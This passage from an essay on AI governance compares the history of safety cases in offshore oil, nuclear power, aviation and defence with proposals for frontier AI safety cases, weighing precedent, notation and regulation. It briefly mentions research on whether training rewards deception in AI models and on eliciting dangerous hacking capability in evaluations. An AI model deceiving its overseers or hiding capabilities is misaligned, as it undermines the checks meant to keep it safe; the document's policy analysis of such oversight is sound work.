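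The dates also make it unlikely that many of the first offshore cases used diagrams. HSE had accepted the cases for existing platforms by the end of 1995, the same year the York researchers complained that the argument in an industrial safety case was hard to find.

Regulators didn't require diagrams later either. In its 2006 principles, HSE asked for a self-contained document that set out the main arguments clearly and succinctly, and an operator could do this in ordinary prose. For drilling rigs, Drilling Contractor (2010) describes a customary layout of six sections, beginning with a guide to the rest of the document and a summary of the safety management system. In its June 2026 guide, the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence, but tells inspectors not to insist on any particular notation.

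This evidence is indirect, because none of these sources gives the number of nuclear or offshore cases that contained diagrams. Some operators probably used diagrams, particularly for computer systems. Still, GSN probably contributed little to any improvement the offshore regime brought about.

In a history that leads up to GSN and CAE, Rushby reports that offshore accidents fell by more than 75% within a decade of Cullen's reforms. He doesn't claim that diagrams caused the fall, but a reader could easily get that impression. He also describes the earlier offshore law as a "Permit To Work" approach, although permits were a company procedure and the goal-setting Act of 1974 already applied offshore.

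### What is known about the notations

Kelly, who helped develop GSN, reports that companies using it understood their arguments better and took less time to agree on them. He bases this on experience and gives no measurements.

Later researchers looked at a wider range of users. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015), in *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation*, describe twelve uses of assurance cases from a range of fields. Their 2017 survey of opinion drew seven claims from interviews and existing literature, including that assurance cases organise information more effectively than conventional methods and that they offer an efficient route to certification. None of the seven is specifically about diagrams. Even *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, which comes from York, where GSN began, calls the evidence for the value of safety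 cases "poor".

*Impending Crisis* also discusses how to improve the research. Patrick Graydon of NASA had proposed hypotheses of the form that one kind of argument gives a certain reader more of a certain benefit than another. The York authors object that this leaves out the type of system and the setting, which researchers can't control because no company would pay to do its safety work twice. That seriously hinders measuring effects on safety, but is less of an obstacle to testing comprehension. Researchers could plant the same mistake in a prose argument and in a diagram, give each version to a different group of assessors, and count how many in each group found it.

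Even a good result on average might not hold for every reader. Heavner and Holloway (2017) note that people who are not graphically inclined can find these diagrams difficult, and propose two alternatives, one laid out as a monograph and the other as tables. *Annex A to Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004), part of the RAF's safety case for the Tornado, explains the GSN symbols before readers reach the two annexes that use them, apparently in anticipation of this problem.

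Kelly claimed that diagrams would give everyone the same understanding of the argument, but Rushby's main complaint is that neither notation fully defines its own symbols. Some meanings depend on the software, and in 2015 specialists were still debating what a GSN "context" was. In the gas fire tree, for example, it is unclear whether the assumption about the dampers applies only to the refuge or also to the time people spend waiting inside it before they board the lifeboats, so two engineers could approve the same diagram but interpret it differently.

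Rushby would make each step above the evidence strictly logical, so that if all the supporting claims are true, the conclusion must be true. The gas fire argument fails that test because people might need 60 minutes, have a refuge that lasts 90, and still die because the lifeboats have burned. The author would have to add a claim that the lifeboats stay usable for an hour and find evidence for it. All remaining doubt would then be about the evidence. Rushby acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether this is feasible.

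Other researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such methods. The inventors of only two had offered any empirical assessment, and Graydon and Holloway found cases where nine gave implausible answers.

Denney, Pai and Habli rate confidence in a computation as a weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in the proof that the software meets it. With equal weights, a perfect proof that the software meets a completely wrong specification would get a score in the middle of the scale, although the software would reliably do the wrong thing. But a company can draw its argument as a diagram without scoring confidence in it, so this problem isn't an objection to the diagrams themselves.

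### Airliners and the lists of industries

Buhl and colleagues name aviation among the industries that use safety cases, and OpenAI cites it as a model of rigour. Clymer and colleagues refer to "six industries", which probably include aviation too. They cite Sujan's review, which the Health Foundation funded, and Rushby lists the six industries in the foundation's report as commercial aviation, cars, defence, petrochemicals, railways and medical devices. If Clymer and colleagues mean the same six, they leave out nuclear power, where British safety cases began.

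Most readers who see "aviation" will think of airliners, which regulators certify differently. In the United States, the manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first settle which regulations apply. They add special conditions for unusual features, such as the data networks on the Boeing 787. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show that it complies.

The central regulation on aircraft system safety takes up less than a page. It requires that failures with very bad consequences be very rare, and that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe. Under the FAA's guidance, a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the entire life of all aircraft of that type. The regulation sets a goal, but manufacturers generally show they have met it by following detailed industry standards. The standard for software, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives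 for the most critical programs. For example, reviewers must check that the detailed software requirements comply with the requirements for the aircraft system.

The manufacturer doesn't have to argue that meeting the 71 objectives makes the software safe. The committee that wrote the standard presumably had reasons for choosing them, but it didn't publish an explicit argument, and Michael Holloway of NASA has since tried to reconstruct one. Without the reasons, users of an early version of the standard often failed to understand why its requirements existed, according to an account that Rushby quotes. DO-178C does mention assurance cases, but as one way for a company to justify a method that departs from the standard.

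Bloomfield and Rushby, however, include an overall safety or assurance case among the steps of traditional engineering, with aircraft flight control as their example. They may be using the term broadly, since Rushby wrote in 2015 that claims, argument and evidence are the "perhaps tacit" basis of any rational certification. In that sense every certified aircraft has a safety case, but so does every product that meets a sensible standard. Calling aviation a safety case industry then no longer distinguishes it from industries that use the prescriptive approach that safety cases supposedly replaced.

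The safety record of airliners is an attractive precedent. Rushby reports that no serious airliner incident has resulted from faulty software, although some have resulted from faulty requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby give the Boeing 737 MCAS crashes as an example, because the manufacturer had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. But this record comes from a rival approach to safety cases, so an AI author who cites it in their favour is mistaken about what produced it. The rival approach has more in common with the "hard standards" that Clymer and colleagues want. The record isn't strong evidence for that approach either. Graydon and Holloway warn in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether software standards work, despite aviation's good safety record.

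Other parts of aviation do use safety cases. Besides air traffic control and military aircraft, Denney lists reducing the vertical separation between aircraft over Africa and Asia, and approving drone operations. *Perspectives on Applying the Safety Case Approach* reports that NASA engineers have written safety cases for real drone flights, and that the aviation regulator reviewed some of them before the flights. Rolls-Royce has used GSN for the control systems of its Trent airliner engines, so a manufacturer may find the method useful even where the regulator doesn't require it.

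The table gives the results of checking the industries that appear most often in these lists. The medical device entry comes from Rushby, and the car entry comes from *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018).

| Industry | Where safety cases apply |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Licensed British sites |
| Oil, gas and chemicals | British offshore platforms; large chemical sites submit safety reports |
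| Defence | British military aircraft and other equipment |
| Railways | British signalling equipment, but no longer train companies |
| Cars | Recommended by the international standard ISO 26262 |
| Medical devices | Required by the US regulator for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients |
| Aviation | Air traffic control, airspace changes and some drone flights, but not the usual certification of airliners |

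Critics of the AI literature make similar slips. Feakins and colleagues cite the 1992 offshore regulations as the current requirement, although ministers have replaced them twice. They also use aerospace to explain why safety cases should cover a system's whole life, saying that aerospace systems are safe because of careful engineering decisions and not just because test aircraft don't crash. That is true, but manufacturers made many of those decisions without having to write a safety case.

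### Claims without arguments

Feakins and colleagues also compare AI safety cases with what safety engineers expect. One of their complaints is that a CAE template from AISI researchers connects evidence directly to the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument in between.

Suppose a developer's evidence is that its model failed 50 hacking tasks. A reviewer would still need to know whether the tasks resembled real attacks, whether the testers tried hard enough to get the model to succeed, and whether an attacker with better tools could do more with the model. The developer should answer those questions in the argument. Without an argument, the reviewer has to guess how the developer got from 50 failures to "no risk".

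As a general rule, though, the complaint is too strict. In Kelly's account of GSN, a goal can rest directly on evidence once it is narrow enough. In his example, a fault analysis and test results directly support the goal that an industrial press can close at a dangerous moment only if a component fails. The diagram in Feakins and colleagues' own case study also ends in goals supported by evidence. The trouble with the cyberattack claim is that it is far too broad for any set of tests to establish.

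It is also too absolute. Kelly includes the word "acceptably" in his definition of a safety case because perfect safety is unattainable. The top goal in Feakins and colleagues' case study, that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", is too absolute in the same way.

Not all safety engineers share their preference for flexible arguments over hard standards, either. Rushby worries that a custom-made safety case may get little independent review, and recommends basing its outline on templates that many experts have scrutinised, much as they scrutinise standards today.

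### Safety cases written at deployment

The other main complaint is about timing. Feakins and colleagues find that AI safety cases mostly address whether a finished model is safe to release. The developer tests the model, finds no unacceptable danger and argues from that result. Safety engineers would expect the case to begin during development and influence it. For example, a developer worried about biological weapons might change the training data. It might also weigh the danger of a new design whose reasoning people can't read before deciding whether to build it. The case would continue after release, with monitoring, until the developer retired the model.

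Older industries also favour starting the safety case early. Kelly wrote in 2003 that engineers increasingly recognised that they could not leave the safety case until the end, which implies that some had been doing so. The Office for Nuclear Regulation wants a plant's safety case to develop in step with its design. At first the case mostly states intentions and principles, and by the time the plant operates it should have complete arguments and evidence. A company that waits until the plant is finished may discover a flaw that it can no longer afford to fix.

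Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system, and that Hilton and colleagues (2025) consider steps developers could take during development. Hilton and colleagues also ask how far current training methods reward deception, which bears on how to build a model as well as whether to release it. They treat the choice of notation and of the top-level claim as open problems.

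Feakins and colleagues' objection to a separate "pretraining safety case" is less convincing, because nuclear practice already divides safety cases into stages. The regulator expects an adequate case before a project moves to its next stage, and each case has to build on the previous one and record any assumptions that later stages depend on. A pretraining safety case could work the same way. If the developer assumed before training that it would filter out dangerous biology papers, the deployment case would have to show that it had done so.

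Some stages would be harder for a frontier developer than for a reactor designer. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a general-purpose model may become a component in many products, and that its developer usually doesn't know the setting in which each will operate. The companies that build those products would have to analyse many of the hazards themselves. A safety case for the whole life of a model might therefore need several authors, including some the developer doesn't know.

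AI researchers could also reply that their early safety cases, such as AISI's sketches, are research exercises and should not be judged as if a company had submitted them to a regulator. A missing argument in a sketch can be useful if it shows researchers what to work on. This defence is reasonable as long as the sketches remain research. But Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. If either company adapted a sketch to justify releasing a model, it would have to supply the missing arguments before anyone relied on the conclusion.

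## When a simplified precedent weakens the argument for AI safety cases

An error about the history of safety cases matters to AI policy only if an argument depends on it. Correcting the history removes most of the support for the argument that safety cases will make AI safer because they cut offshore accidents. Other parts of the standard account can be wrong without much harm, and some of the best reasons for trying safety cases on frontier AI don't depend on what happened in the North Sea.

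### Whig history and the usable past

In *The Whig Interpretation of History*, Butterfield (1931) used the name "Whig", after the English political party associated with parliamentary liberty, for history that treats the past as progress towards the present. A Whig historian draws a line from Martin Luther to modern freedom, forgets that the line is "merely a mental trick", and comes to treat it as a chain of causes.

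The standard account follows the same pattern. It runs from Piper Alpha through Cullen's report to safer platforms, and a reader can easily extend it to AI. It describes a move from fixed rules in the past to flexible arguments in the future. Butterfield preferred to see the present as the result of a clash between parties, often a result that neither had wanted. The offshore regime partly fits that description. Trade unionists had wanted a different regulator since 1980, oil companies asked for formal safety assessments, and company managers later complained about the detailed rules that came with the assessments.

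Butterfield also thought that Whig historians should have asked why people in the sixteenth century persecuted each other before asking whom to thank for religious liberty. For offshore safety, the equivalent question is why ministers left safety with the department that promoted oil, after two members of their own committee had warned against it. A government deciding who should oversee AI companies could learn more from the answer than from finding out who invented the safety case.

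Holding a policy paper to Butterfield's standard would be unfair, since he couldn't meet it himself. William Cronon, in his president's column for the American Historical Association (2012), points out that Butterfield knew history becomes more Whig as writers shorten it, and that nobody can write history without shortening it. Butterfield's own book on the origins of modern science traces the kind of line he had criticised. But a short version doesn't have to mislead. A writer on AI governance could say in one sentence that Britain has required safety cases offshore since the 1990s, as part of a wider regime, and that nobody has measured their effect separately.

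The American critic Van Wyck Brooks took a friendlier view of choosing from the past, calling in 1918 for a "usable past" that would serve the present. RealClearBooks' *The Use and Abuse of History* (2022) quotes his claim that the spiritual past "yields only what we are able to look for in it". The blogger ebrandom notes in *Usable pasts* (2024) that Brooks's essay is mainly about novels and poetry. A novelist can adopt a forgotten writer as an ancestor without doing harm, even if the link is mostly imaginary, but a government that copies a safety regime for imaginary reasons might leave out the part that worked.

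In *A usable past*, the historian H. W. Brands says this approach draws people to history who would otherwise ignore it, but warns that they often arrive with their minds made up. An AI researcher who looks up Piper Alpha to support a proposal may still go on to read about permits, maintenance and trade unions.

### Likenesses, differences and unknowns

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May offered a more practical check in *Thinking in time* (1986), a book on how decision-makers use history. They wanted to slow what War on the Rocks' *A Framework for Foresight* calls the "plunge toward action". Officials would first list what they know about their situation, what is unclear and what they presume. When someone suggested an analogy, they would list how it was like and unlike their situation before drawing any conclusion. An outline from NASA's history office includes the same steps, along with a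 question for staff to ask, "What is the story?"

The table applies this method to safety cases.

| Point of comparison | Offshore platforms around 1990 | Frontier AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the technology best | The companies | The companies | Likeness |
| Pace of change | Companies kept changing their methods | Very fast | Likeness, though AI changes faster |
| How harm comes about | Engineers understood leaks, fire and smoke fairly well | Experts disagree about the risks | Difference |
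| Setting | One site with a limited crew | Many users with open-ended uses | Difference |
| Number of companies | Dozens | A handful | Difference, in AI's favour |
| Power to refuse permission | HSE had it from 1993 | Britain has no AI regulator with this power | Difference |
| Effect of the written argument on disasters | Nobody has separated it from other changes | Nobody has measured it | Unknown |

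The rows bear on different questions, so counting them can't show whether the analogy is good or bad. For example, the small number of AI companies makes it easier for a regulator to read every safety case but doesn't affect whether the arguments are sound. The unknown in the last row hardly affects whether such a regime is possible, but it matters a great deal to anyone who expects the regime to reduce disasters.

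### How AI researchers use nuclear analogies

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) looked at how researchers use a similar comparison. She searched research databases and the web for English-language works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found 43. She sorted them by the problem they address: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, or safety regulation within one country.

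The works on domestic safety regulation, which include the paper by Wasil and colleagues, are closest to the subject of safety cases. Hatz describes this group as relatively new and "quite optimistic". The researchers tend to want a single outside body with deep technical expertise and a clear mandate to oversee an AI system's development, testing and release. They also want developers to define in advance their limits on risk and the incidents they must report. One draws on nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator responsible for any harm and requires it to carry insurance.

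These proposals include more of what surrounds a safety case than most AI texts on safety cases do. But the optimism is weak evidence that nuclear methods will work for AI. Hatz excluded works that made no recommendation for AI, so her sample might omit researchers who studied nuclear regulation and found nothing to recommend. She also set out to map the lessons researchers draw, not to check their nuclear history.

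The works on international institutions are much less hopeful. Many discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and most of those stress that software is harder to monitor than uranium and that the agency has struggled to enforce its own rules.

Hatz's main conclusion is that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies differ a lot. It can supply concepts, warn against a mistake or make an ambitious proposal easier to discuss. Only copying a policy directly requires the technologies to be closely alike. I think this also holds for safety cases. Engineers can borrow the habit of stating a claim's limits, and an AI company can heed a warning about paperwork, even if no one has shown that a language model resembles an oil platform. Predicting that the same regime will bring the same results requires much more evidence.

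### "Other industries use safety cases, so AI companies can"

This inference requires only that companies can write safety cases and that regulators can review them and refuse permission, so correcting the history does little to weaken it. It holds whether nuclear safety cases began in 1959 or 1965, and removing airliners from the list of examples still leaves reactors and platforms.

The simplified history leaves out that HSE had to recruit a large specialist inspectorate and still fell behind schedule on the first safety cases. A government that wanted to cite the precedent as evidence that safety cases are feasible would also have to budget for the inspectors.

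The precedent also can't show that anyone can write a good safety case for a particular AI model. Buhl and colleagues think developers can already make a reasonable argument that a model is too weak to cause serious harm, but expect that safety cases for more capable models will require research breakthroughs. They argue that this is no reason to delay the requirement, because if nobody can write an adequate safety case for a dangerous model, the developer shouldn't deploy it. The logic is sound, but a regulator would come under heavy pressure to accept a weaker case. HSE accepted many offshore cases based on work that companies had only promised to do.

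### "They cut accidents, so they will make AI safer"

Correcting the history weakens this argument the most. The corrected premise is roughly that platform disasters probably became less likely after 1993, and that safety cases may have helped, along with valves, refuges and new inspectors.

Some invented figures show how much the argument loses. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the risk of disaster really fell. If it did, suppose there is a 50% chance that the written safety cases deserve a large share of the credit, and if they do, a 50% chance that the effect would carry over to AI. Multiplying these gives 20%. Someone who accepts the standard account treats the first two figures as certain and gets 50%, without noticing that most of the history has gone unexamined. (The 20% isn't the chance that safety cases would help with AI, since they might help for reasons that have nothing to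 do with platforms. It is only the chance that this particular argument holds.)

None of the seven AI texts makes the argument explicitly. Buhl and colleagues cannot make it, because they acknowledge how little evidence there is, so correcting the history barely weakens their position. It is a much bigger problem for anyone who tells a minister that the method has worked before.

### "Goals are better than fixed rules"

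Britain's experience supports the claim that goals suit a period when the regulator can't yet say which precautions work. It doesn't show that goals are better than fixed rules in general, because the reformed regime used both, and a fixed rule required some of its most valuable equipment.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend something close to this for frontier AI. Governments would begin with high-level principles, such as a duty to keep risks acceptable, closely supervise how developers meet them, and urgently build up their own expertise. As good practices emerged, regulators would turn more of the principles into specific rules. A few requirements could be specific from the start, such as what information developers must report about a model.

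Schuett and colleagues propose the reverse of the order in the standard account, where rules come first and goals replace them. American nuclear regulation did follow the standard order. According to Schuett and colleagues, it began with specific requirements, which failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and were also considered too burdensome, and it moved towards principles from the 1990s. But because the American military had developed nuclear technology first, officials initially knew more about it than companies did and were in a better position to write rules, an advantage that AI regulators don't have.

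The North Sea is the closer precedent on this point. Officials who knew less than the oil companies took years to write detailed rules, and wrote some in a hurry. After Piper Alpha, it was obvious that pipelines could feed a fire, and the government could simply order companies to fit shutdown valves. An AI regulator might learn which safeguards to require in the same way.

### "Disasters force reform, so governments should act first"

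The claim that major accidents forced safety reforms is too strong. After the Sea Gem drilling rig sank in 1965, offshore workers waited 11 years for the first substantial health and safety regulations. The accidents at Windscale and Flixborough hastened reforms that were probably coming anyway.

Hatz describes a similar pattern in Zaidi and Dafoe's work on the first years of nuclear weapons. Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously discussed handing control of atomic energy to an international body. The atomic bomb had made such radical proposals respectable for a while, but they failed amid Cold War rivalry and fears for national sovereignty, which shows that a shock can create an opportunity for reform without determining the outcome.

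The corrected history still supports the conclusion that governments should act first, and arguably strengthens it. The committee members who dissented in 1980 identified the conflict of interest in offshore regulation eight years before Piper Alpha, so ministers could have dealt with it then. Nobody can know whether that would have prevented the fire.

The drawback of acting early is that governments know less about what can go wrong. Before Buncefield, no assessment of the depot would have predicted such a violent explosion. Early on, detailed technical rules are therefore riskier than measures that help against many different dangers, such as hiring inspectors, collecting incident reports and giving someone the power to stop a dangerous activity.

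### Carrying over the methods as well as the name

Feakins and colleagues argue that precedent supports AI safety cases only if developers also adopt the methods that older industries use. They are right in principle, but the condition they state is weak. Their version of the argument fails only if *no* relevant technique carries over. They acknowledge that every article they surveyed draws on safety engineering in some form, so AI researchers have already met the condition as worded.

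A stronger version would require developers to borrow the techniques that matter most, because the final document alone is the least useful part. In the process that Feakins and colleagues describe, engineers identify hazards and try to remove each one, or make it less likely or less harmful if they can't. They log each hazard and the action taken on it, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The safety case then explains and justifies this work.

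I find this persuasive as engineering, and the Nimrod's open hazards illustrate it well. But nobody has measured which of these techniques prevent accidents, so the engineers rely on professional judgement when they call some of them essential, much as writers on AI governance do when they say the overall method works.

Some safety case methods may not transfer to frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues expect mathematical proofs about software to be hard to apply to general-purpose AI. They also point out that engineers in other fields derive many of their safety requirements from established regulations and standards, which frontier AI mostly lacks.

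The British test of reasonable practicability lets a developer stop once further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. If the harm were infinite, the developer could never stop, because no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. They write that the severity would appear to be infinite if a model had even a tiny chance of wiping out humanity, yet they suggest that the British test eases this difficulty.

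The test can work if someone puts a finite value on the harm. At HSE's 2006 minimum of about £6 million per death averted, removing a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people alive would justify spending at least £48 million. The method carries over in that sense, but it is hard to know whether a given safeguard reduces the risk by one in a billion, one in a thousand or not at all.

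Feakins and colleagues think developers who adopt none of these methods should not call the evidence they present at release a "safety case". Those developers would lose the credibility that comes with the name, but their tests could still be worth doing.

### Reasons that don't depend on the North Sea

A policy paper's proposal can be sound even if its author is wrong about where the idea came from. AI developers would know more about their models than ministers do even if Cullen had never written his report.

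Buhl and colleagues build most of their case on reasons of this kind. They accept that neither rules nor safety cases are better in the abstract, and list the conditions under which safety cases are preferable. They judge that most of these are likely to hold for frontier AI:

- The technology changes so quickly that rules would be hard to write and would soon go out of date.
- Developers have more expertise and information than regulators, so it is efficient to make them work out what is safe.
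- Only a few companies develop frontier models, and they can afford the cost.

They are less sure that the risk is high enough to justify that cost, because experts disagree, but they don't think anyone can rule it out. Schuett and colleagues reason similarly from seven stated assumptions, and say that a more rule-based approach might be better if some of them are false. Arguments like these have an advantage over an argument from precedent because they are easier to check. A reader can find out today how many companies are developing frontier models, but might not be able to tell what safety cases achieved even with another 30 years of offshore records.

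Some of the reasons are stronger than others. Rapid change is a good argument against detailed rules, but it also makes safety cases go out of date, as happened at the THORP nuclear plant.

Developers' knowledge is a good argument for safety cases only if someone supervises the developers. Occidental knew more about Piper Alpha than the government did, but rejected precautions that could have limited the fire. Schuett and colleagues assume that AI companies' incentives also differ from the public interest, and admit it is unclear whether this favours rules or principles. A company might interpret a principle to suit itself, or follow a rule to the letter while defeating its purpose. They therefore want strong oversight, and suggest that some regulators could work permanently in developers' offices.

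They also assume that regulators will find it easier to judge a company's safety practices than to prescribe them. That is plausible, but the offshore record suggests that judging them can still be hard. HSE accepted one platform's claim about explosions before anyone noticed that years of modifications had cast doubt on it.

With few companies to oversee, an AI regulator would have a much lighter workload than HSE, which had 216 safety cases to assess by its first deadline. But it could also depend on those companies for information and future staff. Buhl and colleagues warn that because safety case reviews require so much judgement, they may leave room for undue favours. The safety cases may also be long, technical and partly secret, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the regulator was doing its job.

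Most of these reasons support flexible regulation in general but don't show that companies should present their evidence as a safety case. Buhl and colleagues recognise that a regulator could demand the same information in another form. They prefer a safety case because they think an explicit argument exposes gaps and helps people see exactly where they disagree. Researchers could test this without waiting for accidents, by comparing how often reviewers find a planted flaw with and without an explicit argument.

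Buhl and colleagues also see safety cases as a possible step towards more precise rules. They suggest that regulators could use safety cases to discover good practices at the frontier, then turn those practices into precise rules for later models of similar capability. They add that using safety cases at all may be inadvisable if the technical and institutional problems remain unsolved.

### Critics who shorten the history

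Critics of safety cases can also tell a one-sided history, by condemning the method on the basis of the Nimrod crash alone and leaving out Haddon-Cave's finding that a competent safety case would have saved the aircraft. Neither that one crash nor the quiet decades in the North Sea can show whether safety cases usually work.

AI's differences from oil and nuclear power also don't justify dismissing every precedent. By Hatz's reasoning, those differences are a serious objection to predicting the same results but only a weak objection to learning from a mistake.

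Critics could make better use of the Nimrod as a warning about AI companies that approve their own safety cases.
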